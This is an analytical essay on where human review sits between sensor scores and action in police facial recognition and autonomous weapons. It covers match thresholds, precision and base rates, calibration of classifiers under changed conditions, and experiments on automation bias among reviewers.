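# Human review and automatic action in security systems, from police alerts to autonomous weapons

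## The chain from sensor to action, and where a person can stand in it

Police forces, border agencies and armed forces use computer systems that recognise people, objects or threats in sensor data, such as a face in a crowd, a vehicle on a road or a missile on a radar screen. These systems produce a score for how well the input fits a category or a stored example. In some systems a person reads the score and decides what to do, while in others the machine acts once the score is high enough. Facial recognition and autonomous weapons share most of their structure, although lawyers and officials mostly discuss them separately.

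Two cases from 2026 lie near opposite ends of the range. In November, London's Metropolitan Police announced a six-month trial in which 100 officers may photograph a suspect with a phone, without consent, and compare the picture with a million custody images, according to a report in The Independent summarised by the newsletter Crow's Nest (*London's Metropolitan Police launched a…*, 2026). The officer reads the result and decides what to do. In Ukraine, Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between an attack drone and its pilot. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* in September described a drone that its operator guides to the right area. Software then finds and identifies a target vehicle and steers the drone into it, without a person confirming the target.

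### From sensor to score

Both cases begin with a sensor, here a camera. Software must then detect something worth examining, such as a face or the outline of a truck, and if it fails, nobody is alerted to the miss. The glossary in Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026), which covers cameras at British ports, distinguishes a camera's field of view from its smaller "zone of recognition", where focus and resolution are good enough for a comparison. A person on the police list who crosses the picture outside that zone triggers no alert, so officers don't know there was anyone to check.

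Next, a program called a classifier assigns an input, such as an image or a radar track, to a category and gives a score for that category. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of pictures of people the authorities are looking for. The program turns each face into a template, a string of numbers that describes its features, and measures how similar that template is to every template on the list. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman described a similar process to UNN, in which a drone's computer compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at whatever matches. He added that the computer does not understand the situation as an operator does.

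The system produces a confidence score, usually called a similarity score in facial recognition. A person sets a threshold beforehand, and the system raises an alert or acts when a score is above it. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) requires the official who authorises a deployment to confirm that the threshold will be above 0.64, the level at which Britain's National Physical Laboratory detected no bias and which police forces with the technology already use. A score of 0.64 is a position on one algorithm's scale, not a 64 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. The errors that a threshold lets through depend on who walks past the camera.

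### Review, action and the chance to abort

The phone and the drone differ in what happens when a score passes the threshold. An advisory score is shown to a person, who decides whether to act. In automatic triggering, the system acts when a score passes the threshold, without a person approving the action.

British rules treat live facial recognition alerts as advisory. On the railways, under British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), the system checks whether the image is good enough and compares the face with the watchlist. If it finds a possible match, it shows both pictures to an officer or trained operator, who decides whether to approach the person and records the decision. The force forbids any action on an alert alone. In the Home Office's process at ports, a police officer checks the alert and, if the faces seem to match, refers it to an immigration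 officer, who checks it again. If the two agree, a colleague approaches the passenger and establishes identity, nationality and legal status before deciding on any further action.

The officers at the screen look at the same two pictures that the algorithm has already compared, while the officer who meets the passenger can ask for a passport. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* reports that in January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. Officers did not catch the error, although Thames Valley Police said they had made their own visual assessment before the arrest.

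The last link in the chain is the chance to abort. During a police stop, officers have a long time to do so. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert that reached an officer in a control van in Victoria. Colleagues approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The stop still imposed on him, but the officers could end it at any moment. The commander on the ground at a port can also suspend or end the whole deployment, which stops future alerts.

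When a drone dives at its target, a person's chance to intervene ends early. Many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described it to Business Insider in August 2026. According to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays his account, the pilot picks out the target by eye and marks it, and the software keeps tracking it through the last seconds of flight even if the link fails. A person has approved the particular target, but if a bus pulls up beside a marked truck after the link is lost, the pilot cannot turn the drone away.

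In Ukraine's Operation Spider Web of June 2025, drones launched from lorries attacked Russian air bases. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* repeats the official Ukrainian account that some drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed or fired automatically when a target was detected. On this account, the triggering was automatic, but people had chosen the bases and planned the attack in detail.

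### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe these arrangements by where a person stands relative to the "loop", the cycle from observation to action. With a human in the loop, the system takes each action only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervisor stops it in time. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no one can intervene in the individual action.

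The terms describe single actions, so a human can be out of the loop even if a commander chose to launch the weapon. Under most official definitions, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The broadcaster A News explained in November 2026 that the person who activates it may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. The pilot of a remotely piloted drone can decide the target, time and place.

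Labels such as "human in the loop" describe a design or a rule, and practice can differ from them. Facewatch, a company whose cameras watch for known offenders in British shops, announced in July 2026 that it would send matches of the most serious offenders straight to the police. Biometric Update's *Facewatch retail facial recognition to notify police of repeat offender matches* reports that the alerts arrive within four seconds and that the system includes human review. If the review comes before the alert, the reviewer has less than four seconds to compare two faces. If it comes afterwards, the police have already been alerted. Either way a human is formally present, but the time available is a better guide to the quality of the check than the word "review".

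The same gap exists for a human on the loop who supervises a gun that defends a ship against missiles. The crew can switch the gun to a mode in which it fires by itself, and can order it to hold fire. But a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, and in that time a sailor would have to notice a mistaken engagement, be sure of it and stop the gun. The crew's real decision is therefore whether to switch on the automatic mode in the first place.

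A person can also have more control than the label suggests. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, cites the US Navy's instructions for F/A-18 pilots during a catapult launch. Pilots keep their hands off the stick because a computer sets the climb more safely than they can, and the Navy's manual tells them to "remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the sequence. A pilot who watches closely and could still take the stick is on the loop in the sense used here. Kahn concludes that a human in the loop gives a false sense of security where nobody has asked what the human can contribute. Her example supports that conclusion for flying but carries over less well to identification. A catapult launch repeats under known physics with a known aircraft,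 while a battlefield classifier has to handle objects its designers never photographed and opponents who try to fool it.

### Automation step by step

A single label also hides that designers automate a system piece by piece. Engineers had long ranked whole machines on a ten-level scale, on which more automation meant less human control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced it with a separate scale for each of four functions: finding information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, regardless of the others.

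Six systems show how much the settings vary. One is the Israel Defense Forces' Lavender system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), drawing mainly on press interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describes it as a database that gives people a risk score based on data such as phone calls, messaging records and changes of address. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects a radar's emissions, then flies into the radar.

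| System | Finding | Analysing | Deciding | Acting | Person's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Manual: an officer takes or chooses the picture | Automatic comparison with stored faces | Manual: an officer accepts or rejects the match | Manual | In the loop |
| Live face alerts | Automatic scan of everyone in the zone | Automatic comparison with a watchlist | Software proposes, an officer decides | Manual | In the loop |
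| Military target list (Lavender) | Largely automatic, from surveillance data | Automatic risk score | Software ranks, a person approves, by Israel's account | Crews carry out the strike | In the loop |
| Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic | On the loop |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition (Harpy) | Automatic, in an area that people chose | Automatic match to radar signals | Automatic | Automatic | Out of the loop after launch |
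| Drone with terminal guidance | Pilot, by video | Software tracks the marked object | Pilot marks the target | Software steers to impact | In the loop for the choice, out of it once the link fails |

Live face alerts and a target list have almost the same settings, although a wrong alert may delay a passer-by for ten minutes and a wrong target may kill a family. Parasuraman and colleagues allow for this difference by judging a design first by its effects on human performance, and then by its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. They also hold that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so the columns are less independent than they look. For example, an officer who opens a ranked list starts from the ranking. Wood and colleagues worry that software which nominates targets lets people offload the decision over who might die, even when they formally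 approve every target. They call such software decision support, because it recommends, ranks or lists options for a person to accept or reject, and they think it raises this problem more sharply than many autonomous weapons do. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, is one way a manual setting in the third column can become automatic in practice.

People also make decisions at points the grid omits. Before a face recognition system issues an alert, someone has chosen the watchlist, the location and the threshold. Before a Harpy is launched, someone has chosen the area and may have checked whether civilian radars operate there. If nobody is in the loop after launch, human judgement about the target has to be exercised beforehand.

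### Why operators automate

The need for speed pushes automation towards the deciding and acting end of the chain, as the ship's gun shows. Wood and colleagues expect that in fast air combat, where one pilot directs several autonomous aircraft, commanders may come to see the human as the bottleneck and reduce the human's role further.

The volume of data limits how much of the finding and analysing people can do. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and Reuters puts its watchlist at about 17,000 people. Checking every face against the whole list would take about 51 billion comparisons, too many for officers to make by eye. Military intelligence has the same difficulty with satellite pictures, intercepted calls and drone footage.

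Jamming explains much of the autonomy now in use in Ukraine, especially during the final approach to a target. Drones can also lose their connection without jamming. The Hornet strike drone communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal, and UNIAN notes that steep dives and hard manoeuvres can break the link. Manufacturers sell autonomous guidance as an add-on, such as a module from the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law that fits several models of drone, according to HuffPost. Once a drone has such a module, going from following a marked target to searching for a new one is largely a matter of software. Olena Kryzhanivska, who follows the drone war, wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) that some Russian drones and cruise missiles can already find, select and strike targets without an operator. She also reported that drones with autonomous guidance hit Kyiv on 2 December, but this does not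 establish that they chose their own targets. An expert interviewed by UNN saw distance as a limit on autonomy, because an error over a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to its own side or to civilians.

Staffing is the remaining pressure. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and UNIAN describes autonomy as a way to reduce the decisions each operator must make, so that one person may eventually run many machines at once. Police forces face the same shortage when they review alerts. Biometric Update reports that Facewatch sent its retail clients nearly 300,000 alerts in the first half of 2026, more than 1,600 a day. British Transport Police tell their planners to weigh the size of the watchlist against the number of officers available, because a long list can produce more alerts than the team can handle. An overloaded force can shorten the list or raise the match threshold,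 but with a higher threshold it misses more of the people it is looking for.

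## How a threshold turns scores into errors

A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones, and two rates describe this trade-off. The hit rate, h, is the share of real targets that score above the threshold. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of non-targets that do. An officer looking at an alert needs to know its precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Precision depends on h, f and the base rate, b, which is the share of everything examined that really is a target.

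### Precision and the base rate

If cameras scan N faces, bN of them belong to people on the watchlist and (1 − b)N do not. The system raises bhN correct alerts and (1 − b)fN false ones. Precision is the number of correct alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

precision = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

In a hypothetical deployment, cameras scan 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to people on the watchlist. With a hit rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the system finds 18 of those 20 people and raises false alerts for about 100 of the other 99,980. About 118 alerts are raised and 18 are correct, a precision of about 15 per cent. If the false alarm rate falls to 1 in 10,000 and the hit rate stays the same, there are about ten false alerts and precision rises to about 64 per cent.

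The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that the false alarm rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most deployments, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). A system at that limit would raise no alert for 99.9 per cent of innocent passers-by, but 85 per cent of its alerts could still be wrong.

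London's police report a much lower rate of false alerts. Reuters quotes a Metropolitan Police officer who counted ten among more than three million faces in a year, or about 1 in 300,000. At that rate the illustrative crowd would produce about one false alert every three days, and precision would be about 98 per cent. The count depends on officers' judgement after each alert. If they classify alerts correctly, the base rate is a weaker objection to live facial recognition in London today than the illustration suggests.

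Published error rates also use different denominators. The Met's rate of 0.0003 per cent, reported in BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, is a share of faces. The news site South East Londoner reports that the force's false alert rate fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. That must be a share of alerts, since 0.56 per cent of three million faces would be almost 17,000 false alerts. The share of alerts that are false is one minus the precision, and is much more useful for judging whether an officer is about to stop the wrong person. Any single accuracy figure is ambiguous in the same way, including the 90 per cent reported for Israel's Lavender system.

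### What a higher threshold costs

The National Physical Laboratory measured how h and f change together in Corsight Apollo 4, a live facial recognition program. The test used video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, in which 401 recruits each walked past the cameras about ten times among the ordinary crowd. Testers compared the video with a list of about 180,000 custody pictures, adding the recruits' pictures to count hits and leaving them out to count false alarms. The laboratory scaled its rates to a more realistic list of 18,000, and the table applies them to the illustrative crowd of 100,000 with 20 wanted people. The thresholds are on Corsight's own scale, so they cannot be compared with the minimum of 0.64 that the Metropolitan Police set for their deployments.

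| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 18.8 | 120 | 14% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18.3 | 53 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 17.9 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17.3 | 5 | 78% |

As the threshold rises, the hit rate falls slowly, while false alerts halve about every 3.5 points. At a threshold of 63 the testers saw no false alerts in about 4,000 passes, but the hit rate was down to 83.1 per cent. Even if every pass had been an independent trial, seeing no false alerts would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,300 against the full list.

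The hit rates probably overstate somewhat how well the system performs, because the weather was bright on every day of filming and the recruits were told not to look down at their phones. Even so, the hit rate at threshold 55 ranged from 84 per cent on one July day in Oxford Street to 93 per cent on another at Piccadilly Circus. The laboratory notes that the mix of recruits differed between days, which accounts for part of the gap.

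The false alarm rate also grows in proportion to the watchlist, because the program compares each face with every picture on it. At threshold 55 the laboratory expects 1 false alert in 5,700 passes with 18,000 pictures and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. A shorter list therefore produces fewer alerts, but not necessarily a higher share of correct ones. If a force deletes nine names out of ten at random, f and b both fall tenfold and precision stays the same. Precision improves only if the force keeps the people who are most likely to walk past that camera.

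One threshold can also produce different false alarm rates for different groups. In the Corsight test at threshold 50, the rate for black women, scaled to a list of 18,000, was about 1 in 375, well above the College of Policing's ceiling, while no white participant triggered a false alert. The sample is small, since ten people accounted for all 21 false alerts at that setting. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports a wider gap in laboratory tests of Police National Database searches, with false alarm rates of 5.5 per cent for black subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent for white subjects. If the base rate were the same in each group, an alert about a black person would be much less reliable than one about a white person, although the officer would see the same kind of message.

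In a search of stored images, the operator chooses how many of the top matches to return as well as the threshold, as the National Physical Laboratory (2025) explains in a report on another algorithm. With no threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database still produces a full list of candidates. The false alarm rate is then 100 per cent, and the person reading the list is the only safeguard against a mistaken arrest.

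### The threshold that does least harm

Suppose that a system has flagged one particular person or object, and that p is the probability that it really is a target. Let H be the harm of acting against something that is not a target, and B the harm of wrongly holding back from something that is. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)H, and holding back has an expected harm of pB. Acting does less expected harm when (1 − p)H is smaller than pB, which rearranges to:

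act only if p > H / (H + B)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, then H = 99, B = 1, and the system should act only when p exceeds 0.99. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The crew of a ship under missile attack on an empty sea may judge that missing a missile is 99 times as bad as shooting at a flock of birds, and then anything with a probability above 0.01 of being a missile is worth firing at.

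Engineers can measure h and f at every setting, but no experiment can determine H and B. Someone has to decide how many strangers the police may stop to find one fugitive, or how much risk to a family justifies an attack on a truck. Choosing a threshold is therefore a value judgement, even if the person who sets it thinks of it as a technical matter.

Choosing a threshold implies such a judgement even when nobody states it. In the table, lowering the threshold from 60 to 55 finds an average of half a wanted person more and adds 12 or 13 false alerts, or about 24 for each additional person found. A force that prefers 55 to 60 is acting as if missing a wanted person were at least 24 times as bad as a false alert. Lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 adds about 73 false alerts for each additional person found. These ratios are rough because they rest on few events (two false alerts in the test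 at 60, seven at 55 and 21 at 50), but they clearly rise as the threshold falls.

Precision is an average over strong and weak matches, so it can overstate the chance that a particular alert is correct. In the illustration, 26 per cent of the alerts at a threshold of 50 are correct, but only a little over 1 per cent of those scoring between 50 and 55 are. The rule above applies to each case separately. A weapon whose targets were right 99 per cent of the time overall could still fire at some objects for which p was far below 0.99.

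The rule also assumes that acting against a real target does no harm, which is seldom true in war. If an attack on a real target causes harm C, for example to people living next door, the condition becomes p > H / (H + B − C). Once C is as large as B, no probability is high enough, because the attack does at least as much harm as good even if the identification is certain.

The rule also leaves out a third option, looking again. An alert on a screen does not harm an innocent passer-by until an officer acts on it, so a force can reasonably set a low threshold for alerts and require much stronger evidence before an arrest. An automatic trigger has to meet the higher standard at once. Experiments are needed to measure how much a reviewer improves these numbers. Whether the law allows anyone to weigh a wrongful killing against a missed target in this way depends on what it means by doubt.

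### Why nobody knows p

A commander who had settled on H and B would still need p, which the classifier does not supply. Facial recognition similarity scores are not probabilities. Many other classifiers produce numbers between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities, but these can be treated as probabilities only if the classifier is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors, defines a detector as calibrated when, for example, about 80 per cent of its predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct.

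Engineers can often repair a badly calibrated classifier after training. The usual method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced in 2017. Engineers compare the classifier's scores with the right answers on examples held back from training, then find a single number by which to divide its raw outputs so that its confidence matches how often it is right. The method works as long as new cases resemble those examples.

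This assumption fails when the base rate changes, even if the camera and the software stay the same. In the illustration, an alert multiplies the odds that someone is on the watchlist by h/f, which is 900. Precision is then 15 per cent where one passer-by in 5,000 is on the list, less than 2 per cent where one in 50,000 is, and 99 per cent at a checkpoint where one person in ten is.

The rate of correct alerts per face scanned can differ widely between deployments. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 11 alerts, all correct, among about 15,800 faces in Harrow on 6 January, and two, both correct, among about 5,900 in Harlesden two days later. Two alerts are too few to show a real difference between the two places. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that British Transport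 Police scanned more than 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. At Harrow's rate, that many faces would have produced about 230 correct alerts.

Big Brother Watch called the figures laughable, but the false alert is almost exactly what the Met's rate of 1 in 300,000 would predict, so the software may have worked as well at the stations as on the street. A system with a hit rate of 90 per cent misses two wanted people in a row only one time in a hundred, which suggests that hardly anyone on the list walked past. That low base rate would explain the precision of zero. In Western Australia, a police trial in 2026 produced 209 alerts from more than 905,000 faces, and eight of them were wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. That is a precision of 96 per cent, though the police again judged their own alerts.

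Base rates can change faster in a military setting than on a shopping street. A road that carries an armoured column on Monday may carry refugees on Wednesday, and the same score would then correspond to a lower probability that the object is a tank.

### Calibration when conditions change

Changes in what the sensor sees can also worsen calibration. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this finding to Ovadia and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse on unfamiliar data even where accuracy partly holds up. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a preprint on driving cameras, Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on pictures of clear daytime traffic and tested them, without adjustment, on fog, rain, snow and night. They computed each detector's expected calibration error by grouping its detections by score, taking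 the gap in each group between the average score and the share that were correct, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

The calibration error of DETR, a transformer-based detector, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, when its scores were off by an average of 58 percentage points. The error of Faster R-CNN, an older design, rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain. Three versions of YOLO, a family of fast detectors, stayed below 0.03 in all conditions and were slightly better calibrated in bad weather than in good. DETR also detected objects poorly in clear weather, so its high error may be due as much to how the team trained it as to its design.

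The YOLO models were well calibrated, but their detection accuracy, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people, fell by more than half at night. The newest version found only five of the 22 trucks in the night pictures. Calibration error is calculated only from the detections a system makes, so it does not count missed objects. It is also a weighted average, so if most detections have low scores, miscalibration among the few very confident ones, where an automatic trigger would act, barely changes it.

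*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar lesson from two earlier studies. In both, researchers tuned their thresholds once, on data like the training data, then used them in new conditions, where neither procedure guarantees a miss rate. In one of the studies, recalibration corrected the detector's confidence in fog, but its ability to locate objects still got worse.

Military recognition relies heavily on radar, which works at night and through cloud. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested a modern network on radar pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle. It identified 96.8 per cent of them correctly in the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8 per cent in new ones, where guessing would score 2.5 per cent. The network had partly learned to recognise the surroundings instead of the vehicle. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle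 and left only its surroundings, accuracy was still 75.6 per cent in the familiar scenes, but 6.9 per cent in the new ones. Hiding the background in the new scenes raised accuracy to 30.8 per cent, so the surroundings had been causing some of the errors.

Shaya also simulated an army's incomplete reference library. At the widest gap in angle, the network recognised 22.4 per cent of vehicles when the training set had no pictures from the test angle. When the training set included some vehicles from that angle, the network recognised only 9.0 per cent of the missing ones and assigned most of them to types it had seen from that angle. A network may therefore mistake a civilian truck that the library covers badly for a vehicle that it covers well, and an army is likely to photograph enemy vehicles most carefully.

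The preprint measures accuracy but does not examine the scores. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that radar detectors tend to become overconfident when echoes differ from those in training, and may assign high confidence to the wrong category. If the same is true of vehicle recognition, a high threshold would not screen out the errors that Shaya found.

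Some methods partly correct poor calibration in new conditions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including medical scans and wildlife photographs, and compared ways of recalibrating them. Adding a small set of unrelated pictures to the recalibration data made single classifiers better calibrated in new conditions, and averaging several classifiers also helped. But better calibration in new conditions often came with worse calibration in familiar ones, so a user has to guess beforehand which conditions the classifier will face.

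Specialised training does not reliably help. In tests of models that analyse satellite and aerial images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that models with specialised pre-training had larger calibration errors, on average, than general-purpose ones at every level of every kind of image damage tested. Shaya found that a model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images relied more on the background than one pre-trained on ordinary photographs. Neither result comes from a fielded weapon, and armies do not publish such tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether military classifiers do better.

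### Repeated looks

All the rates so far apply to a single look, but a camera on a drone may classify 30 frames a second. If each look at a non-target has a chance f of a false trigger, and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false trigger in n looks is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f = 0.001, that chance is about 10 per cent after 100 looks, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. At 30 frames a second, 1,000 looks take about 33 seconds.

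A system that only advises can still be useful despite this, because a false alert takes up some of an officer's time and the next one may be correct. A weapon that fires once, at the first object that scores above the threshold, gets no later chance to be correct. If the area it searches contains no real targets, any trigger is false, and a longer search makes a false trigger more likely.

Designers can require several matches before the system acts. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses this rule for systems that compare people with large amounts of data. If an innocent person undergoes k independent comparisons, each with a chance q of a false match, the expected number of false matches is kq. With q = 0.001, a system requiring three matches flags an innocent person with a probability of about 8 per cent after 1,000 comparisons and about 58 per cent after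 3,000. The rule therefore works only until coincidences alone produce the required number of matches.

Successive video frames, however, are not independent. They show the same object from nearly the same angle, in the same light and against the same background, so whatever caused the classifier's error in one frame is still there in the next. Shaya chose not to divide the radar pictures at random between training and testing because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates.

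The Corsight test shows the effect in people. At threshold 55, all seven false alerts came from three of the 401 recruits. If the errors had been independent, they would have fallen on seven different people about 95 per cent of the time. The three recruits triggered false alerts on seven of their roughly 30 combined passes, or about 23 per cent, compared with an average of 0.17 per cent across all recruits. Their faces probably resembled someone on the list.

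For most people, then, the formula overstates the danger of walking past the same camera every day, but for a few it badly understates it. Requiring agreement across many frames also adds less safety than it seems to. If frames were independent, the chance of three false matches in a row at f = 0.001 would be one in a billion. But if a truck looks like a rocket launcher from the north-east, a drone approaching from that direction may misidentify it in every frame until it hits. A picture from another direction, or from a different kind of sensor, is a much better check than the next hundred frames.

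## What people do with a machine's advice

When a score is advisory, official rules rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. The value of this check depends on how often reviewers reject false alerts and how often they reject correct ones. Researchers have run experiments on both, and the results at first seem to contradict each other.

### The reviewer as a second filter

A reviewer works as a second filter behind the threshold. Let c be the share of false alerts that the reviewer rejects, and d the share of correct alerts that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Review lowers the hit rate from h to h(1 − d) and the false alarm rate from f to f(1 − c), so the formula for precision becomes:

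precision after review = bh(1 − d) / (bh(1 − d) + (1 − b)f(1 − c))

At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the system produced 18 correct alerts and about 100 false ones in the example crowd of 100,000 people. The table shows how many of these alerts different reviewers would accept.

| Reviewer | c | d | Correct alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 18 | 100 | 15% |
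| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 50% | 50% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Catches half of the false alerts | 50% | 10% | 16.2 | 50 | 24% |
| Catches nearly all of the false alerts | 95% | 10% | 16.2 | 5 | 76% |

If a reviewer rejects a share c of false alerts and a share d of correct ones, review multiplies the odds that an alert is correct by (1 − d) / (1 − c). With d at 10 per cent, that factor is 1.8 when c is 50 per cent and 18 when c is 95 per cent. If c and d are equal, the factor is 1 and precision stays the same. A force that counted only rejections might mistake a reviewer who rejects half of all alerts at random for a careful one, although that reviewer would let half of the detected suspects go.

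A reviewer also has to do better than simply raising the threshold. In the Corsight test, raising the threshold from 50 to 55 removed two-thirds of the false alerts and less than 3 per cent of the correct ones. A reviewer who removes half of the false alerts and a tenth of the correct ones does worse on both counts. Human review is most useful when the reviewer has evidence that the score leaves out, such as a passport, a tattoo or the knowledge that the wanted man is already in prison.

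If the machine is very accurate, a mediocre reviewer can do more harm than good. At the false alarm rate that London's police report, the crowd would produce 18 correct alerts and, on average, a third of a false one. A reviewer who rejects 50 per cent of false alerts (c) and 10 per cent of correct ones (d) would lose about 11 wanted people for each innocent person spared. That may be too many for a brief police stop but acceptable for an air strike on a house, depending on H and B, the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly holding back.

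If the two officers who check each alert at British ports made their mistakes independently, each with c at 50 per cent and d at 10 per cent, precision in the example would rise to about 37 per cent. But both officers look at the same pair of pictures, so a resemblance that fools one may well fool the other. The alerts are also difficult cases, since the algorithm has already rejected nearly everyone who does not resemble a person on the list, so tests on easy pictures would overstate c.

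### When following the machine is a mistake

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). Much of the experimental work goes back to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who observed both errors in a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). People with a reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events it did not flag, and followed its recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

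Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's correct advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described it in 2015 as a reaction to seeing an algorithm make a mistake. In the filter model, errors of commission lower c and algorithm aversion raises d.

Following wrong advice can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability a, a machine is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the person is right are a(1 − r) to r(1 − a), so the person should keep their answer only if a is greater than r. Someone with good reason to think the machine is better at the task should switch to its answer, and will sometimes adopt a wrong answer as a result. Experimenters usually count every such case as automation bias.

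If people answer before they see the advice, c also depends on their own skill. Let s be the probability that someone abandons a right answer when the machine contradicts it. If nobody changes an answer that the machine agrees with, then:

c = a(1 − s)

A reviewer who is right 60 per cent of the time unaided can catch at most 60 per cent of the machine's errors, even if they never change an answer after seeing its advice.

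### Abandoning a right answer

In the largest experiment with a military theme, run in 2022 and published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while people who knew a little relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most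 rounds they then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and chose at random whether it was right.

Kahn and colleagues analysed errors in the easier rounds, in which participants could check every feature against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). The size of these totals indicates that they include trials in which the algorithm was right, when nobody could make this error. For trials with wrong advice only, their statistical model predicted rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, roughly double because about half of the advice was wrong. These higher figures are more useful for judging a reviewer, because they describe what people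 do when the machine has made a mistake.

Even the higher figures leave out people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice, so c was at most about 92 per cent for the cadets and 82 per cent for the public. The true values would be lower by the share of first answers that each group got wrong. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. If even half of the gap between the groups lasted into the scored rounds, the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft would have raised their c more than their resistance to bad advice did.

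Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in decision-making and AI made them less prone to automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own model gives this explanation little support, because after controlling for group, neither people's background in AI nor their practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the test in May 2025, three years after the public did, and were volunteers from one American institution who received a little course credit.

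The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right equally often under both descriptions, so the cadets were relying on what the researchers told them. If officers rely on their army's test reports in the same way, their trust will be well calibrated only if those reports are accurate.

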